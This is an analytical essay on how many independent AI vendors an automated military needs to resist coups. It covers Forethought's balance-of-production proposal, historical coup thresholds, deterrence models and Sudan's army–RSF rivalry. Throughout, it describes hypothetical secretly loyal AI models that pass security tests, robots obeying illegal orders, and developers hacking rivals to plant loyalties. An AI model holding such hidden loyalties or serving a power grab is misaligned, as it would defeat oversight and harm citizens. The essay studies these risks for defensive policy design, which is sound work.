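# How many independent AI vendors a stable balance among automated security forces needs

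## Why the number of vendors matters

A balance among AI vendors is a proposed safeguard against coups in a state whose armed forces and police run largely on artificial intelligence. A vendor here is a company that trains and supplies the AI models that direct or operate security-force systems, including armed drones and robots and the software that passes orders to them. If one company supplied everything, whoever controlled its models would control the state's whole means of force. The state would instead buy from several independent companies, so that no single one could carry out a coup or enable someone else to. Rulers have long split their human troops among rival guard units for the same reason, a practice that political scientists call counterbalancing. It is hard to determine how many vendors the safeguard requires.

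### What a coup needs today

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, the researcher Tom Davidson distinguishes two kinds. In a military coup, officers use troops to remove a government. In an executive coup, a sitting head of state strips away the courts, the legislature and other checks until nothing restrains him. Davidson's main example of an executive coup is Venezuela.

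Both kinds need people who obey. A general who announces that he has taken power does not yet have it. Davidson follows the political scientist Naunihal Singh, whose book *Seizing Power* explains how such an announcement becomes true. Soldiers do not want to fight other soldiers from their own country, so each tries to end up on the winning side, and what each does depends on what he expects the rest to do. Plotters therefore try to shape those expectations. They take a radio station and broadcast a claim of victory modest enough to believe. They occupy a few important buildings, and everyone else's silence then seems to confirm the broadcast. Some call the senior officers into a room, tell them that everyone present has already agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

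This is how very small forces have won. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and ten soldiers carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that proposes using several vendors. The same mechanism protects mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so a plotter who asks for help can expect refusal or arrest. Plotters also need cooperation after the coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because of widespread discontent.

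Automated forces remove the need for consent. A robot that fully replaces a soldier has no career to protect and no relatives among the protesters. Its behaviour in a constitutional crisis depends on whom its makers trained it to obey before the crisis began. A plotter who controls that training, or who holds the position the robots are trained to obey, doesn't need to persuade anyone else. Strikes and civil disobedience also become much less effective if the new ruler can replace the strikers with AI workers.

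Forethought is concerned with AI that outperforms top human experts in fields such as weapons design and cyber offence, and with fully autonomous weapons in wide use. It expects military competition to overcome the caution of armies, but that forecast could be wrong. Even so, the danger exists before automation is complete. Sixty people once deposed a president while the army stood aside, so a partly automated force could do it too.

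### Three sources of risk

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar trace the added risk to three things, one of which is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. In one of their scenarios, a state hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. The scenario doesn't require anyone to be planning a coup when the state buys the robots. Davidson suggests in Filan's interview that current American law might permit robots that simply follow the president's instructions.

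A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group against the system's stated rules. According to Forethought, the most likely source is the leadership of an AI company. A chief executive whose staff consists mostly of obedient AI systems could tell them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into their successors, and the army would eventually adopt models that had the loyalty but had passed every security test. Researchers have already made small demonstration models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act. No one has shown that such a loyalty could stay hidden through years of military testing, but Forethought argues that it would be very hard to detect if the company that built the model were far ahead of everyone able to inspect it.

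The remaining source is exclusive access, where a handful of people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to plan, persuade, break into other people's military systems, or secretly design and build their own weapons.

Having more vendors helps against some of these dangers more than others. Forethought's list of rules includes one against relying on a single provider, but only as a protection against secret loyalties. Against robots that obey one leader, Forethought would divide command among several officials, and against hacking, it would use AI to harden the defences first. Limiting the rule to secret loyalties seems slightly too narrow. Forethought points out that if one company's AI designs most military systems, those systems may share the same flaws, and an attacker who finds a few flaws can then capture most of the force. Using several vendors would make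 capturing that much of the force harder. It would do little against a private robot army built in secret, which wouldn't involve the state's own systems.

### The balance-of-production proposal

The paper's remedy, "balance of production", has two layers. First, a state should have multiple providers of autonomous military AI systems, such as drones and robots, so that if any one of them had subverted its systems, this would be "insufficient to enable a coup". This safeguard fails if all the providers rely on models from one AI developer, because that developer could subvert every product at once. The second layer is therefore to have several AI projects supply the models that design the military systems and the models that pilot them.

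The AI that designs a weapon matters as much as the AI that pilots it. Defence contractors may all use the leading developer's AI for engineering to stay competitive, so five brands of drone can depend on one vendor. If that engineering model is secretly loyal, it could plant a loyalty or a back door in a weapon that carries another firm's name.

Both the rule and its fuller statement use the word "multiple" rather than giving a number. The paper's test is that one subverted provider must not be enough, and no particular number of vendors is certain to pass it. Two vendors pass if each can and will stop the other, but five fail if one of them runs most of the force or if four do nothing to stop the fifth.

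The paper also argues that having several vendors helps before any crisis. Developers of similar ability can deploy systems that monitor each other's in high-stakes settings, and they can audit each other's models. If one company were far ahead, nobody outside it could audit its models competently. The vendors therefore have to be close in capability, and a second one two years behind the first may add very little protection.

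A state that decided it needed seven equally capable vendors might also be unable to find them. Forethought noted that, as of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a demanding test of graduate-level science questions. It expected the field to shrink further as training costs rose and as governments felt pressure to merge projects for security. It also cited contrary evidence, including that more than twenty groups had trained models near the frontier since 2020.

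### Who might misuse the force

"Enough vendors to prevent a coup" means little until one says whose coup, and the answer differs for three threats.

Balance of production addresses the case where a single vendor is subverted. That vendor's systems would serve an illegal seizure of power, perhaps because its leaders built them to or because an employee, a foreign intelligence service or a hacker tampered with them. The other vendors are honest in this case, so the outcome depends on whether their share of the force is large and ready enough to stop the subverted systems.

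Several vendors might also act together. The test in the proposal covers only "any one" provider, so a state could pass it and still fall to two companies whose leaders had made a deal. Protecting against pairs takes more vendors than protecting against individual ones, and protecting against larger groups takes still more. The number needed depends on whether such deals would form and last, which is more a question of incentives than of software.

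In the third case every vendor may be honest, and the danger comes from a head of state or senior commander who gives illegal orders through the proper channels. Splitting the contract among ten companies does not help if all ten build machines that obey him. The number of vendors matters only if the models evaluate orders themselves and refuse some of them. Armies do not currently buy such models. Forethought describes the military AI of 2025 as built exclusively to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for legal compliance. If the models could refuse, a leader with powerful AI advisers could search for a legal argument or loophole that gets a given model to comply. With several models trained separately by different companies, he would need arguments that work on enough of them instead of on a single model. He could also try to replace a vendor whose systems refuse, a possibility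 that the Pentagon's suppliers have already had to consider.

### Seizure and deadlock

A balance can fail by seizure, in which part of the force backs an illegal takeover and the rest does not stop it. The seizure threshold is the smallest part of the force that can make a takeover succeed, given how the rest behaves. A balance can also fail by deadlock, in which the forces do not carry out lawful orders because the vendors' systems disagree or one of them refuses. Deadlock is a failure even if nobody overthrows the government, because it can leave the army unable to respond to an invasion.

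Safeguards against unlawful orders tend to make lawful orders easier to block, and vice versa. If every vendor's systems must accept an order before it takes effect, a single subverted vendor cannot deploy the army on its own, but it can block deployment indefinitely. If one vendor's acceptance is enough, lawful orders almost always take effect, but so do unlawful ones.

Deadlock can also lead to a seizure of power. Filan suggested to Davidson that a coup would be hard to start if the AI systems in a force were about as diverse in their loyalties as people are. Davidson disagreed, saying that 10% of the systems, if secretly loyal to the plotter, would be enough if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a confused constitutional crisis. An instruction to do nothing when in doubt stops an armed robot from joining a coup, but if 90% of an army follows it, they also won't resist the other 10%.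 The plotter then doesn't need a radio broadcast to make them passive, as earlier plotters did. Any count of vendors should therefore specify what the honest vendors' systems will do if another vendor's systems try to seize power.

### What "independent" means

For this purpose, two vendors are independent if they have separate owners, staff, models and training. Each condition removes a way for one act to subvert both. A common owner could give both companies the same instruction, and an engineer or contractor with access to both could tamper with both. Two products built from the same underlying model may share a hidden disposition, however different they look. Forethought warns of a workforce of AI systems, adapted in many ways, that all descend from one secretly loyal model built to stay loyal through later changes.

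Separate training is the hardest condition to check, because it covers the data, the code and, increasingly, the AI systems that do the development work. If two companies use a third company's AI to write their training code, the third has a way to tamper with both companies' models. Vendors can also lose their independence after the buyer has signed the contracts. A leading developer with strong hacking abilities could break into its rivals and make their models secretly loyal to itself, without any change to the buyer's list of suppliers.

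### Illustrative figures

Some arithmetic helps in comparing different numbers of vendors, but nobody has measured the inputs it needs. We can assume that each vendor has a 5% chance of wrongly backing an attempted seizure, and a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a lawful order or being unavailable when one arrives. Real vendors would differ from one another, and a failure rate of one order in twenty would be far too high for a working army. The figures show how the risks change with the number of vendors and are not estimates of their size.

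Suppose each vendor independently has a 5% chance of backing a seizure of power. The chance that at least one of *n* vendors would back it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one vendor, about 23% for five and about 40% for ten. The chance that all of them would is 0.05ⁿ, or one in 3.2 million for five vendors. Buying from more vendors therefore makes it more likely that the state has bought from a bad one, and it helps only if one bad vendor is not enough for a seizure to succeed. The same calculation applies to refusals. If each of five vendors can veto an order and has a 5% chance of refusing a lawful one, nearly one lawful order in four fails.

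The figure of one in 3.2 million comes from multiplying five 5% chances together, which is valid only if the vendors fail independently. If a shared loophole, or tampering in an earlier model that all five systems were built from, could compromise all five at once, the chance of losing the whole force rises back towards 5%, and paying for the other four vendors adds little protection.

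## How large a share of the force one vendor can hold

Buying from more vendors shrinks each one's share of the force, so the simplest count starts from shares. Suppose *N* vendors supply equal parts of the force and a plot controls *k* of them. The plotters then hold *k*/*N* of the force. If *s* is the seizure threshold, they fall short of it when *k*/*N* is less than *s*, which rearranges to:

*N* > *k*/*s*

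If half the force is enough to take power and vendors hold equal shares, the state needs at least three vendors to be safe from one subverted vendor, because with two, each would hold half. To be safe from two vendors acting together, it needs at least five, because two out of four would also hold half. If a fifth of the force is enough, the state needs at least six vendors to be safe from even one.

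The buyer knows neither *k* nor *s*. The value of *k* depends on which companies might act together, but there is some historical evidence about *s*, which suggests that it is far below half.

### How few troops past coups needed

In February 1966, 500 soldiers from an army of 10,000, or 5%, brought down Kwame Nkrumah's government in Ghana, according to Ruth First's *The Barrel of a Gun* (1970), a study of African coups. Dowse's *Military Police Rule* records that Colonel Kotoka, who announced the coup on the radio, nevertheless spoke for "the Military, in cooperation with the Ghana police". With a threshold of 5%, the rule gives 21 vendors.

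Other cases look more extreme. Forethought put the 1981 Ghanaian coup at ten soldiers, while an opinion piece in Talking Drums (1983) counts "about eight men" and blames the president for failing to mobilise everyone else. In the Congo, Colonel Mobutu took the capital, Leopoldville, with 200 men. According to First, no one else there controlled a larger force, so 200 men was a large force for the city, though small for the whole country.

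Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (2016), the revised edition of a handbook for plotters first published in 1968, turns that local comparison into a method. Luttwak counts only the forces whose location and equipment let them intervene where the coup happens, usually the capital, in the 12 to 24 hours before the plotters control the machinery of government. In his example, Portugal in 1967, the armed forces numbered about 150,000, but around 100,000 soldiers were in Africa, and many of those at home lacked training or transport. He concludes that perhaps 4,000 could have intervened effectively. Half of them would have been 2,000 people, or 1.3% of the armed forces.

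The vendor count should therefore use each vendor's share of the systems that can act in the capital within a day. If a state bought a fifth of its robots from each of five vendors but one of them supplied the whole capital garrison, the state would have only one vendor for this purpose. Dividing the contract by region would produce that result, while mixing vendors within each garrison would avoid it. Long-range drones could make more of the national force relevant, since they don't need the troop transports that Portugal lacked.

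A vendor's share should also include the support systems it controls. Luttwak imagines a loyal brigade of 3,000 men stationed 300 kilometres from the capital and dependent on aircraft to get there. Plotters could keep it away with the help of its communications staff, the aircrews, or the guards or controllers at an airport. He estimates that losing perhaps 1% of its people could leave such a brigade unable to intervene. In an automated force, a company whose software routes messages or manages air traffic might similarly immobilise every other vendor's weapons, even if it supplied none itself.

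However, a list of small successful coups is a biased sample. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu, 2024) uses a standard dataset of 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. Zhu argues that plotters mostly act when they expect to win, because the consequences of failure are so severe. If so, 5% was enough in Ghana in 1966 partly because the plotters had picked a moment when others would stand aside.

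A second coup attempt in Accra failed. In April 1967 Lieutenant Samuel Arthur led a 122-man reconnaissance unit against key points in the city before dawn, according to GhanaWeb (2020). That was a little over 1% of the army, on First's figure for the year before. By her account, he followed much the same pattern as the 1966 coup, which one of its leaders had described in print. His men killed Kotoka, by then a general and a member of the ruling council. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, notes that the attempt collapsed when mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted the plotters and arrested them. The outcome depended on whether anyone resisted, so the two attempts don't show that the threshold in Ghana lay between 1% and 5%.

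### The threshold depends on resistance

Naunihal Singh's account of coups, which Davidson relies on, centres on this dependence. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. He rejects the idea that a coup is a battle, which he associates with Luttwak, or a kind of election among officers.

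As Orbach (2017) explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the plotters of the Soviet coup of August 1991 lost even though they had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's side. Yeltsin's people persuaded the public and the army that soldiers were deserting the plot in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they called off the attack on parliament. On Singh's theory, *s* has no fixed value.

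A crude model shows what resistance does to the count. Suppose that a fraction *r* of the honest force resists while the rest does nothing, and that the larger active side wins, with ties going to the plotters. A plot holding a share *x* succeeds if *x* is at least *r*(1 − *x*), so the threshold is:

*s* = *r*/(1 + *r*)

For one subverted vendor, the rule then becomes *N* > 1 + 1/*r*. If all the honest systems resist, the threshold is 50% and three vendors are enough. If a quarter resist, it falls to 20% and the state needs six. If a tenth resist, it is about 9% and the state needs twelve. If none resist, no number of vendors is enough. The model leaves out surprise and bluff, and it would have predicted the wrong winner in 1991. I think its main lesson still holds: raising resistance from a tenth to a quarter does as much good as doubling the number of vendors from six to twelve.

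Rulers who split their troops among rival guards counted on resistance of this kind, and political scientists have tested statistically whether that strategy works. Among human troops, *r* emerges during the crisis from what each unit expects of the others, but developers can partly set it beforehand for AI systems by training the models to resist an illegal seizure. They would also have to decide how much weight a model should give to reports of other systems' actions, because a model that waits for the majority could be deceived by a false broadcast, much as an officer can.

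Singh's theory has relevant weaknesses. Orbach objects that Singh's sample begins in 1950 and that seven of his eight case studies come from Ghana. In Japan in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers under junior officers occupied large parts of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down. Everyone accepted his authority, so nobody whose support mattered could back the rebels after that. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a major television station and broadcast their claim to power, but the president reached the public through an aide's iPhone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

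An authority that every vendor's systems recognise could therefore raise *r* across the whole force with one message. This would help against a subverted vendor, but it is dangerous if the authority is the person attempting the coup, because the systems would obey him too.

### Unequal shares

Real contracts would rarely come out equal. One way to describe an unequal division is by its effective number, the number of equal-sized vendors that would be as concentrated as the actual ones. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

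effective number = 1/(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*ₙ²)

If three vendors hold 60%, 20% and 20% of the force, the squares of their shares are 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04, which add up to 0.44. The effective number of vendors is 1 divided by that sum, or about 2.3. If the three vendors held equal shares, the sum would be one third and the effective number would be 3.

Using the effective number in the rule in place of *N* can give the wrong answer. With a threshold of 50%, the rule requires more than two vendors. The 60/20/20 division has an effective number of 2.3 and would pass, although its largest vendor could seize power alone. A force with 51% from one vendor and 1% from each of 49 others has an effective number of about 3.8, higher than the 3 for equal thirds, even though one vendor holds a majority.

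The largest share is always at least one divided by the effective number, and at most the square root of that fraction. With a threshold of 50%, a force with an effective number of 2 or less always fails the test against a single subverted vendor, and one with an effective number above 4 always passes. Between 2 and 4, the buyer has to look at the shares themselves. The direct test is whether the *k* largest shares add up to less than *s*. The effective number is more useful for comparing how concentrated different forces are.

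### What each added vendor costs

If a single vendor's share is enough to seize power, an extra vendor only adds another possible source of a plot. If each vendor has the same illustrative 5% chance, *p*, of backing a seizure, the chance that at least one of *N* vendors does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which rises from 5% with one vendor to 9.75% with two. A state that replaces its only supplier with two equal ones therefore nearly doubles its risk if half the force is enough to seize power.

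The table extends the calculation for a threshold of 20%, on the assumption that vendors go bad independently and that all the bad ones serve the same plot.

| Equal vendors | Share of each | Subverted vendors needed to reach 20% | Chance that at least that many are subverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 9.75% |
| 5 | 20% | 1 | 22.6% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 2 | 3.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 2 | 8.6% |
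| 11 | 9.1% | 3 | 1.5% |

The risk rises with each added vendor up to the fifth, drops sharply at the sixth, and then starts to rise again. A buyer who plans for six vendors but runs out of money after five therefore faces a higher risk than with one.

Very low thresholds are more troubling. At 5%, the share that was enough in Ghana in 1966, the chance of a successful plot rises to 64% with twenty vendors. Adding a twenty-first vendor satisfies the rule, because no single vendor can then reach the threshold, but the chance that at least two of the 21 are subverted is still 28%, far above the 5% risk from a single supplier. As the number of vendors grows, the subverted share of the force settles near *p*. Adding vendors therefore eventually makes the state safe if *s* is larger than *p*, but not if it is smaller.

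These figures depend heavily on the assumption that all the subverted vendors serve one plot. Two vendors subverted by different groups might obstruct each other, in which case the figures for larger numbers of vendors are too pessimistic. But a state that must rely on its enemies disagreeing has a weaker safeguard than the rule alone suggests. It would do better to raise the threshold by making the honest systems more likely to resist, or to use audits to lower each vendor's chance of subversion.

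### The case for fewer developers

Some dangers other than coups, such as racing between developers, are reasons to have fewer companies. A developer that expects a rival to deliver first has a reason to cut short its tests, including those that might reveal a secret loyalty, while a sole supplier has less reason to hurry. This argument has some force, but merging a country's own companies would not remove the foreign competition that worries Forethought. The buyer can also reduce racing among domestic vendors by fixing each one's share of the contract in advance, so that a vendor gains less by finishing first.

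Adding vendors reduces the danger of a coup once each one's share is small enough, but it raises the risk of theft. A foreign state that wants a powerful model needs to steal only one, so each additional developer gives it another chance, however many there already are. Besides improving security, a single national project could pool computing power, as Forethought notes. Merging would also save money, because training a model costs a great deal and serving another customer costs little. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, so six vendors that each paid for a run of that size would spend more than six billion.

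However, Forethought argues that having only one frontier project makes an AI-enabled coup significantly more likely. A government project might be so many years ahead that outsiders couldn't audit it competently. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks, and to build protections against coups into any central project they create. Relying on a single model also makes theft more dangerous. A thief could use the stolen model to search for flaws in the entire force, whereas stealing one of six models would directly expose only a sixth of it.

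The argument from theft is weakest where several developers already exist. They hold valuable models whether or not the army buys from them, so buying from a third one doesn't add a company for thieves to target. But it may create a new military version of that company's model, which the state would have to guard.

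## Two vendors: deterrence or deadlock

Two is the smallest number of vendors that can check each other, and a state can use them in two ways. It can adopt a concurrence rule, under which an order takes effect only if both vendors' systems accept it. The main risk of this rule is paralysis. Alternatively, the state can let each vendor's systems run half the force and rely on each half to deter the other, which risks a war.

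### Requiring both to accept

With the illustrative 5% error rates, a single vendor would carry out 5% of unlawful orders and block 5% of lawful ones. Under a concurrence rule, an unlawful order succeeds only if both vendors wrongly accept it, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. A lawful order fails if either vendor refuses it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If one vendor's acceptance were enough, 9.75% of unlawful orders would succeed and 0.25% of lawful ones would fail.

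| Arrangement | Unlawful order carried out | Lawful order blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 5% | 5% |
| Two vendors, both must accept | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two vendors, either may accept | 9.75% | 0.25% |

Adding a second vendor under a concurrence rule therefore lowers one risk by 4.75 percentage points and raises the other by the same amount. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often each kind of order comes up and how much harm each mistake does. If a state issues a thousand lawful orders for every unlawful one, the rule is worthwhile only if carrying out an unlawful order does more than a thousand times the harm of blocking a lawful one. That is plausible for orders to move armed robots into the capital, which are rare and could end the constitution. It is much less plausible for patrols and fuel deliveries. A sensible state would require concurrence only for a short list of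 dangerous orders.

The 0.25% figure also assumes that neither vendor's systems can act without the other's approval. If one company's models fly the drones and the other's only review the orders, subverted flight models can act without approval. The state needs a lock that neither vendor built and that releases the weapons only after both vendors' systems approve. The state then has to trust the lock's maker as a third supplier.

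### When the two disagree

Suppose vendor A's system accepts an order and vendor B's refuses it. If the order is lawful, B is wrong, and the chance of this split is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%. If the order is unlawful, A is wrong, and the chance is 0.05 × 0.95, which is the same. The disagreement therefore provides no new evidence about whether the order is lawful or which vendor is wrong. An official who thought beforehand that the order was 90% likely to be lawful should still think so.

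Agreement is far more informative. Both systems would accept about 90% of lawful orders but only 0.25% of unlawful ones, so joint acceptance is 361 times as likely if the order is lawful.

The official could do better if one vendor were known to be more reliable. If A errs 1% of the time and B errs 5% of the time, the same split is about five times as likely with a lawful order as with an unlawful one. But a vendor with a secret loyalty would behave well until the order that mattered, so its record would look excellent too. The systems could also give reasons. A lawyer can check a refusal that cites a particular statute, although a capable subverted system could cite statutes as well.

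Someone outside the two vendors therefore has to decide. At these error rates, the vendors would disagree about 9.5% of orders, whether lawful or not. A judge could settle those disagreements if the rule covered a few orders a year, but not if it covered hundreds a day.

### Giving each vendor half the force

Two equal vendors fail the share test if half the force is enough to take power, but they may still deter each other. A plotter who controls one half might win but might also lose everything, so he may prefer to keep what he has.

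Let *p* be his chance of winning, *G* the value he puts on power, *L* the loss he suffers if he fails, and *V* the value of leaving things as they are. He holds back if:

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* < *V*

Solving for *p* gives the highest chance of success at which he still holds back:

*p* < (*V* + *L*)/(*G* + *L*)

Suppose that power is worth 100 to him, failure is worth −100, and the status quo is worth 30. He is deterred as long as his chance of winning is below 130/200, or 65%. In an even fight between two halves, his chance would be 50%, so he is deterred by a margin of 15 percentage points.

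But the fight is even only if the other half resists. If it stands aside, the plotter wins. If it resists with probability *ρ*, his overall chance of winning is 1 − *ρ*/2, which is below 65% only when *ρ* is above 70%. So he is deterred only if he thinks the other vendor's systems are more than 70% likely to resist, and models that default to inaction would not deter him.

The status quo also matters. A chief executive whose company has a secure contract has more to lose than one who expects the state to drop the company next year. If the status quo is worth only 10 to the plotter, the 65% limit falls to 55%. A policy of replacing vendors to discipline them can therefore weaken deterrence while the state carries it out.

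### How fear breaks deterrence

So far the plotter has gained nothing by moving first. Suppose instead that surprise raises the attacker's chance of winning to 60%. With the same values as before, an attack is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100, or 20, which is still less than the 30 from peace. Neither side would attack if it were sure the other wouldn't.

But neither side can be sure that the other will wait. Let *q* be the chance that the other side is about to strike. A side that waits gets 30 if no attack comes and −20 if one does, so waiting is worth 30 − 50*q*. A side that strikes gets 20 if the other waits and 0 if both strike at once, so striking is worth 20 − 20*q*. Striking becomes the better choice once *q* is above one third. If surprise raises the chance of winning to 64%, waiting is still better for a side that is sure it won't be attacked, but striking becomes the better choice once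 *q* is above one fifteenth.

Each side can also infer that the other is making the same calculation. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examines how small initial probabilities of attack might grow as each player's fear feeds the other's. In a version presented in *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), each side knows how much it would lose by attacking but not how much its opponent would, and there is a small chance that the opponent will attack whatever happens. Those with the least to lose by attacking do so out of fear. This increases the danger to those with slightly more to lose, so they attack too, and so on. Under some assumptions everybody attacks, although all of them would have preferred mutual peace.

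Repeated dealings often help rivals cooperate, but they are little use here. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. One who keeps the peace and is shot can't retaliate later, so they need a sheriff. Fearon is writing about states, which have no authority above them, whereas two vendors in one country are subject to its government and courts. But if the vendors' systems make up the country's entire armed force, the government has no separate force to use against them.

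This matters even if software feels no fear, because an honest vendor's models have to follow some rule about when to resist a seizure. If they wait for proof, a plotter strikes first, but if they act on suspicion, a false alarm could start the fight. Baliga and Sjöström note a similar risk, that a faulty early-warning system could lead a country to fire its missiles.

The best remedy is to make surprise less valuable by ensuring that each half can survive an attack and still fight. Mixing vendors within each garrison makes this harder because it puts each vendor's weapons next to the other's, where a surprise attack might destroy most of them. A state with two vendors could reduce that danger by storing ammunition separately and delaying its release, but it would then respond more slowly to a foreign attack.

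### Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces

Sudan's rulers tried a balance of this kind with human troops. According to Gulf News' *Who are Sudan's paramilitaries and why are they fighting with army*, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) emerged in 2013 from the Janjaweed, a militia that President Omar al-Bashir had unleashed in the western region of Darfur. The Conversation's *Sudan armed forces are on a path to self-destruction* reports that Bashir strengthened the RSF and the intelligence service to counterbalance the regular army, partly to prevent a coup. The RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, grew rich on gold exports and on the war in Yemen, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates paid for his men. Verhoeven's *Surviving revolution and democratisation*, which draws on more than a decade of interviews with Sudanese officers, reports that army commanders warned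 Bashir about a "state within the state" but that he wasn't interested.

The balance did not keep Bashir in power. When mass protests threatened his government in 2019, Hemedti and the head of the intelligence service decided it was finished and began manoeuvring for a place in whatever came next. The army's generals risked being left behind by their rivals, which on Verhoeven's account was one reason they joined in removing the president. Once a coup looked likely, the rivalry Bashir had expected to protect him gave each force a reason not to be the last to join.

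The new rulers shrank the intelligence service and took away its paramilitary department, which left the army and the RSF as the two main armed powers. In June 2019 the RSF massacred 128 protesters in Khartoum, by the Carnegie Endowment's count. Verhoeven thinks army leaders may have encouraged the operation and then held back the support they had promised, so the blame would fall on Hemedti. Either way, Hemedti now had reason to fear prosecution under a civilian government, and he needed the protection of the army's commander, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. Although the two forces spied on each other and competed for posts and businesses, they carried out a coup together with the intelligence service in October 2021 and arrested the prime minister, Abdalla Hamdok.

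Burhan and Hemedti's partnership lasted eighteen months, which fits the theory that coalitions of two are unstable. A proposed deal to end the political crisis required the RSF to merge into the army. The National's *Rift between Sudan's army and paramilitary poses threat to security* (2023) reports that Burhan refused to sign without precise terms for the merger, while Hemedti would accept it only as part of a wider restructuring of the armed forces. Hemedti wanted ten years for the merger and Burhan wanted two, according to *'Eating Their Young'*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI. Both sides were recruiting heavily in Darfur while they argued.

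The deterrence condition helps explain why a dispute over a timetable was so dangerous. A merger would have taken away Hemedti's independent force and much of what peace was worth to him. Any promise to treat him well afterwards would have come from people he could no longer resist. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power like this can break down bargaining and lead to war. Spreading the merger over ten years would have slowed the shift, but left two rival armies in the capital during that time.

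Fighting broke out in April 2023. It is unclear how far either commander acted from fear of being attacked, but neither won quickly. The army took 23 months to recover the presidential palace, in March 2025, and announced full control of the capital shortly afterwards, according to ACLED's *Two years of war in Sudan* (2025). That October the RSF captured El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, as allAfrica's *Sudan Timeline October-December 2025* reports. In mid-November 2026 the army was advancing on Al Nuhud, an RSF-held city in West Kordofan, and RSF commanders were defecting, according to The National's *Al Burhan's forces push towards RSF stronghold* (2026). The Rio Times' *Sudan Army Claims New Gains in Kordofan* (2026) found no confirmed humanitarian truce that month.

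Sudan's civil war has killed at least 59,000 people, according to the conflict monitor ACLED, cited in The New Indian Express' *A look at Sudan's brutal civil war by the numbers*. Other estimates run from 40,000 to 250,000 because reliable figures are hard to obtain, according to allAfrica's *Sudan*. About 14 million people have had to leave their homes, and parts of the country are in famine. Drones caused nearly 73% of the 2,230 civilian deaths that the UN verified between January and October 2026.

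### What carries over to vendors

Neither Sudanese force could simply depose the other, which is what a balance is supposed to ensure. But the balance did not stop them from seizing power together, and when they fell out, their similar strength turned what might have been a short coup into a long war.

The long war is the part of Sudan's experience least likely to be repeated with AI vendors. The RSF had gold, foreign funding, its own recruiting grounds and a region to retreat to. An AI company may also have a large income from other customers, but it has no territory. Its systems would need ammunition, fuel, spare parts and data centres. If the state kept these out of the vendors' hands, it could cut off supplies to a rebellious half of the force and disable it within weeks. Bashir's successors could not do this to Hemedti. Control of supplies would help much less against a seizure of power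 that takes a single day, because the weapons would already be loaded and charged.

The joint coup and the danger of ending the arrangement are more relevant. The coup required only a common interest in keeping civilians out of power. If a state announces a two-year plan to move all its systems to vendor A, anyone who has subverted vendor B learns how long they have left to act. The state could lower the risk by removing B's systems from the capital first, or by disarming them before it announces anything.

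Sudan is also only one case, and it is notorious because it ended so badly. Countries where two rival forces watched each other for decades without incident attract less attention, so the statistical studies of rival guard units are a fairer test of whether two equal forces are especially dangerous.

### Could a court break the tie?

A defender of two vendors can reply that a deadlocked army cannot carry out a coup either. If both vendors must approve any move into the capital and one refuses, the robots stay in their barracks. A court or a committee of the legislature can then examine the order and break the tie. The state gets the protection that the 0.25% figure represents without having to accept every wrongful refusal or find a third frontier AI company.

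A human tie-breaker works well when an order can wait. A government that wants armed robots at a demonstration can usually spare a few hours for a judge, and if it can't persuade the judge, the robots probably shouldn't be sent. But the tie-breaker is in effect a third voter, so the state is relying on something close to a majority vote. The tie-breaker therefore needs to be as independent of the vendors as they need to be of each other. For example, if a judge asks vendor A's AI model to analyse the dispute, vendor A in effect gets two of the three votes.

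The court also has to be able to rule. Sudan's plotters arrested the prime minister at the start of their coup, and plotters facing an automated army would have the same reason to target the judges. The state could give signing keys to judges in several cities and let any three of them issue a ruling. If no ruling arrives, the armed systems should stay where they are. These measures don't help much in an executive coup, because the head of state may have filled the court with his supporters years earlier.

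If a force split, the subverted half would not obey a ruling, but the ruling could rally the honest half, as the emperor's order did in Tokyo in 1936.

Waiting for a court is dangerous when the order concerns an attack from abroad. The 9.75% figure describes accidental refusals scattered over many orders, but a foreign enemy who had subverted one of the two vendors would time the refusal for the invasion. Subverting one vendor would be enough to paralyse the whole army. A missile attack may also leave only minutes for a decision, too few for a hearing.

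The state could therefore let either vendor's acceptance be enough for urgent defence, such as shooting down incoming missiles, and keep the concurrence rule for the capital. Because a plotter would then try to describe his coup as urgent defence, the state should define the exception by place and type of weapon, which a lock can check, and not by the order's stated purpose. Air defences at the border can operate on one approval without giving anyone the means to occupy parliament.

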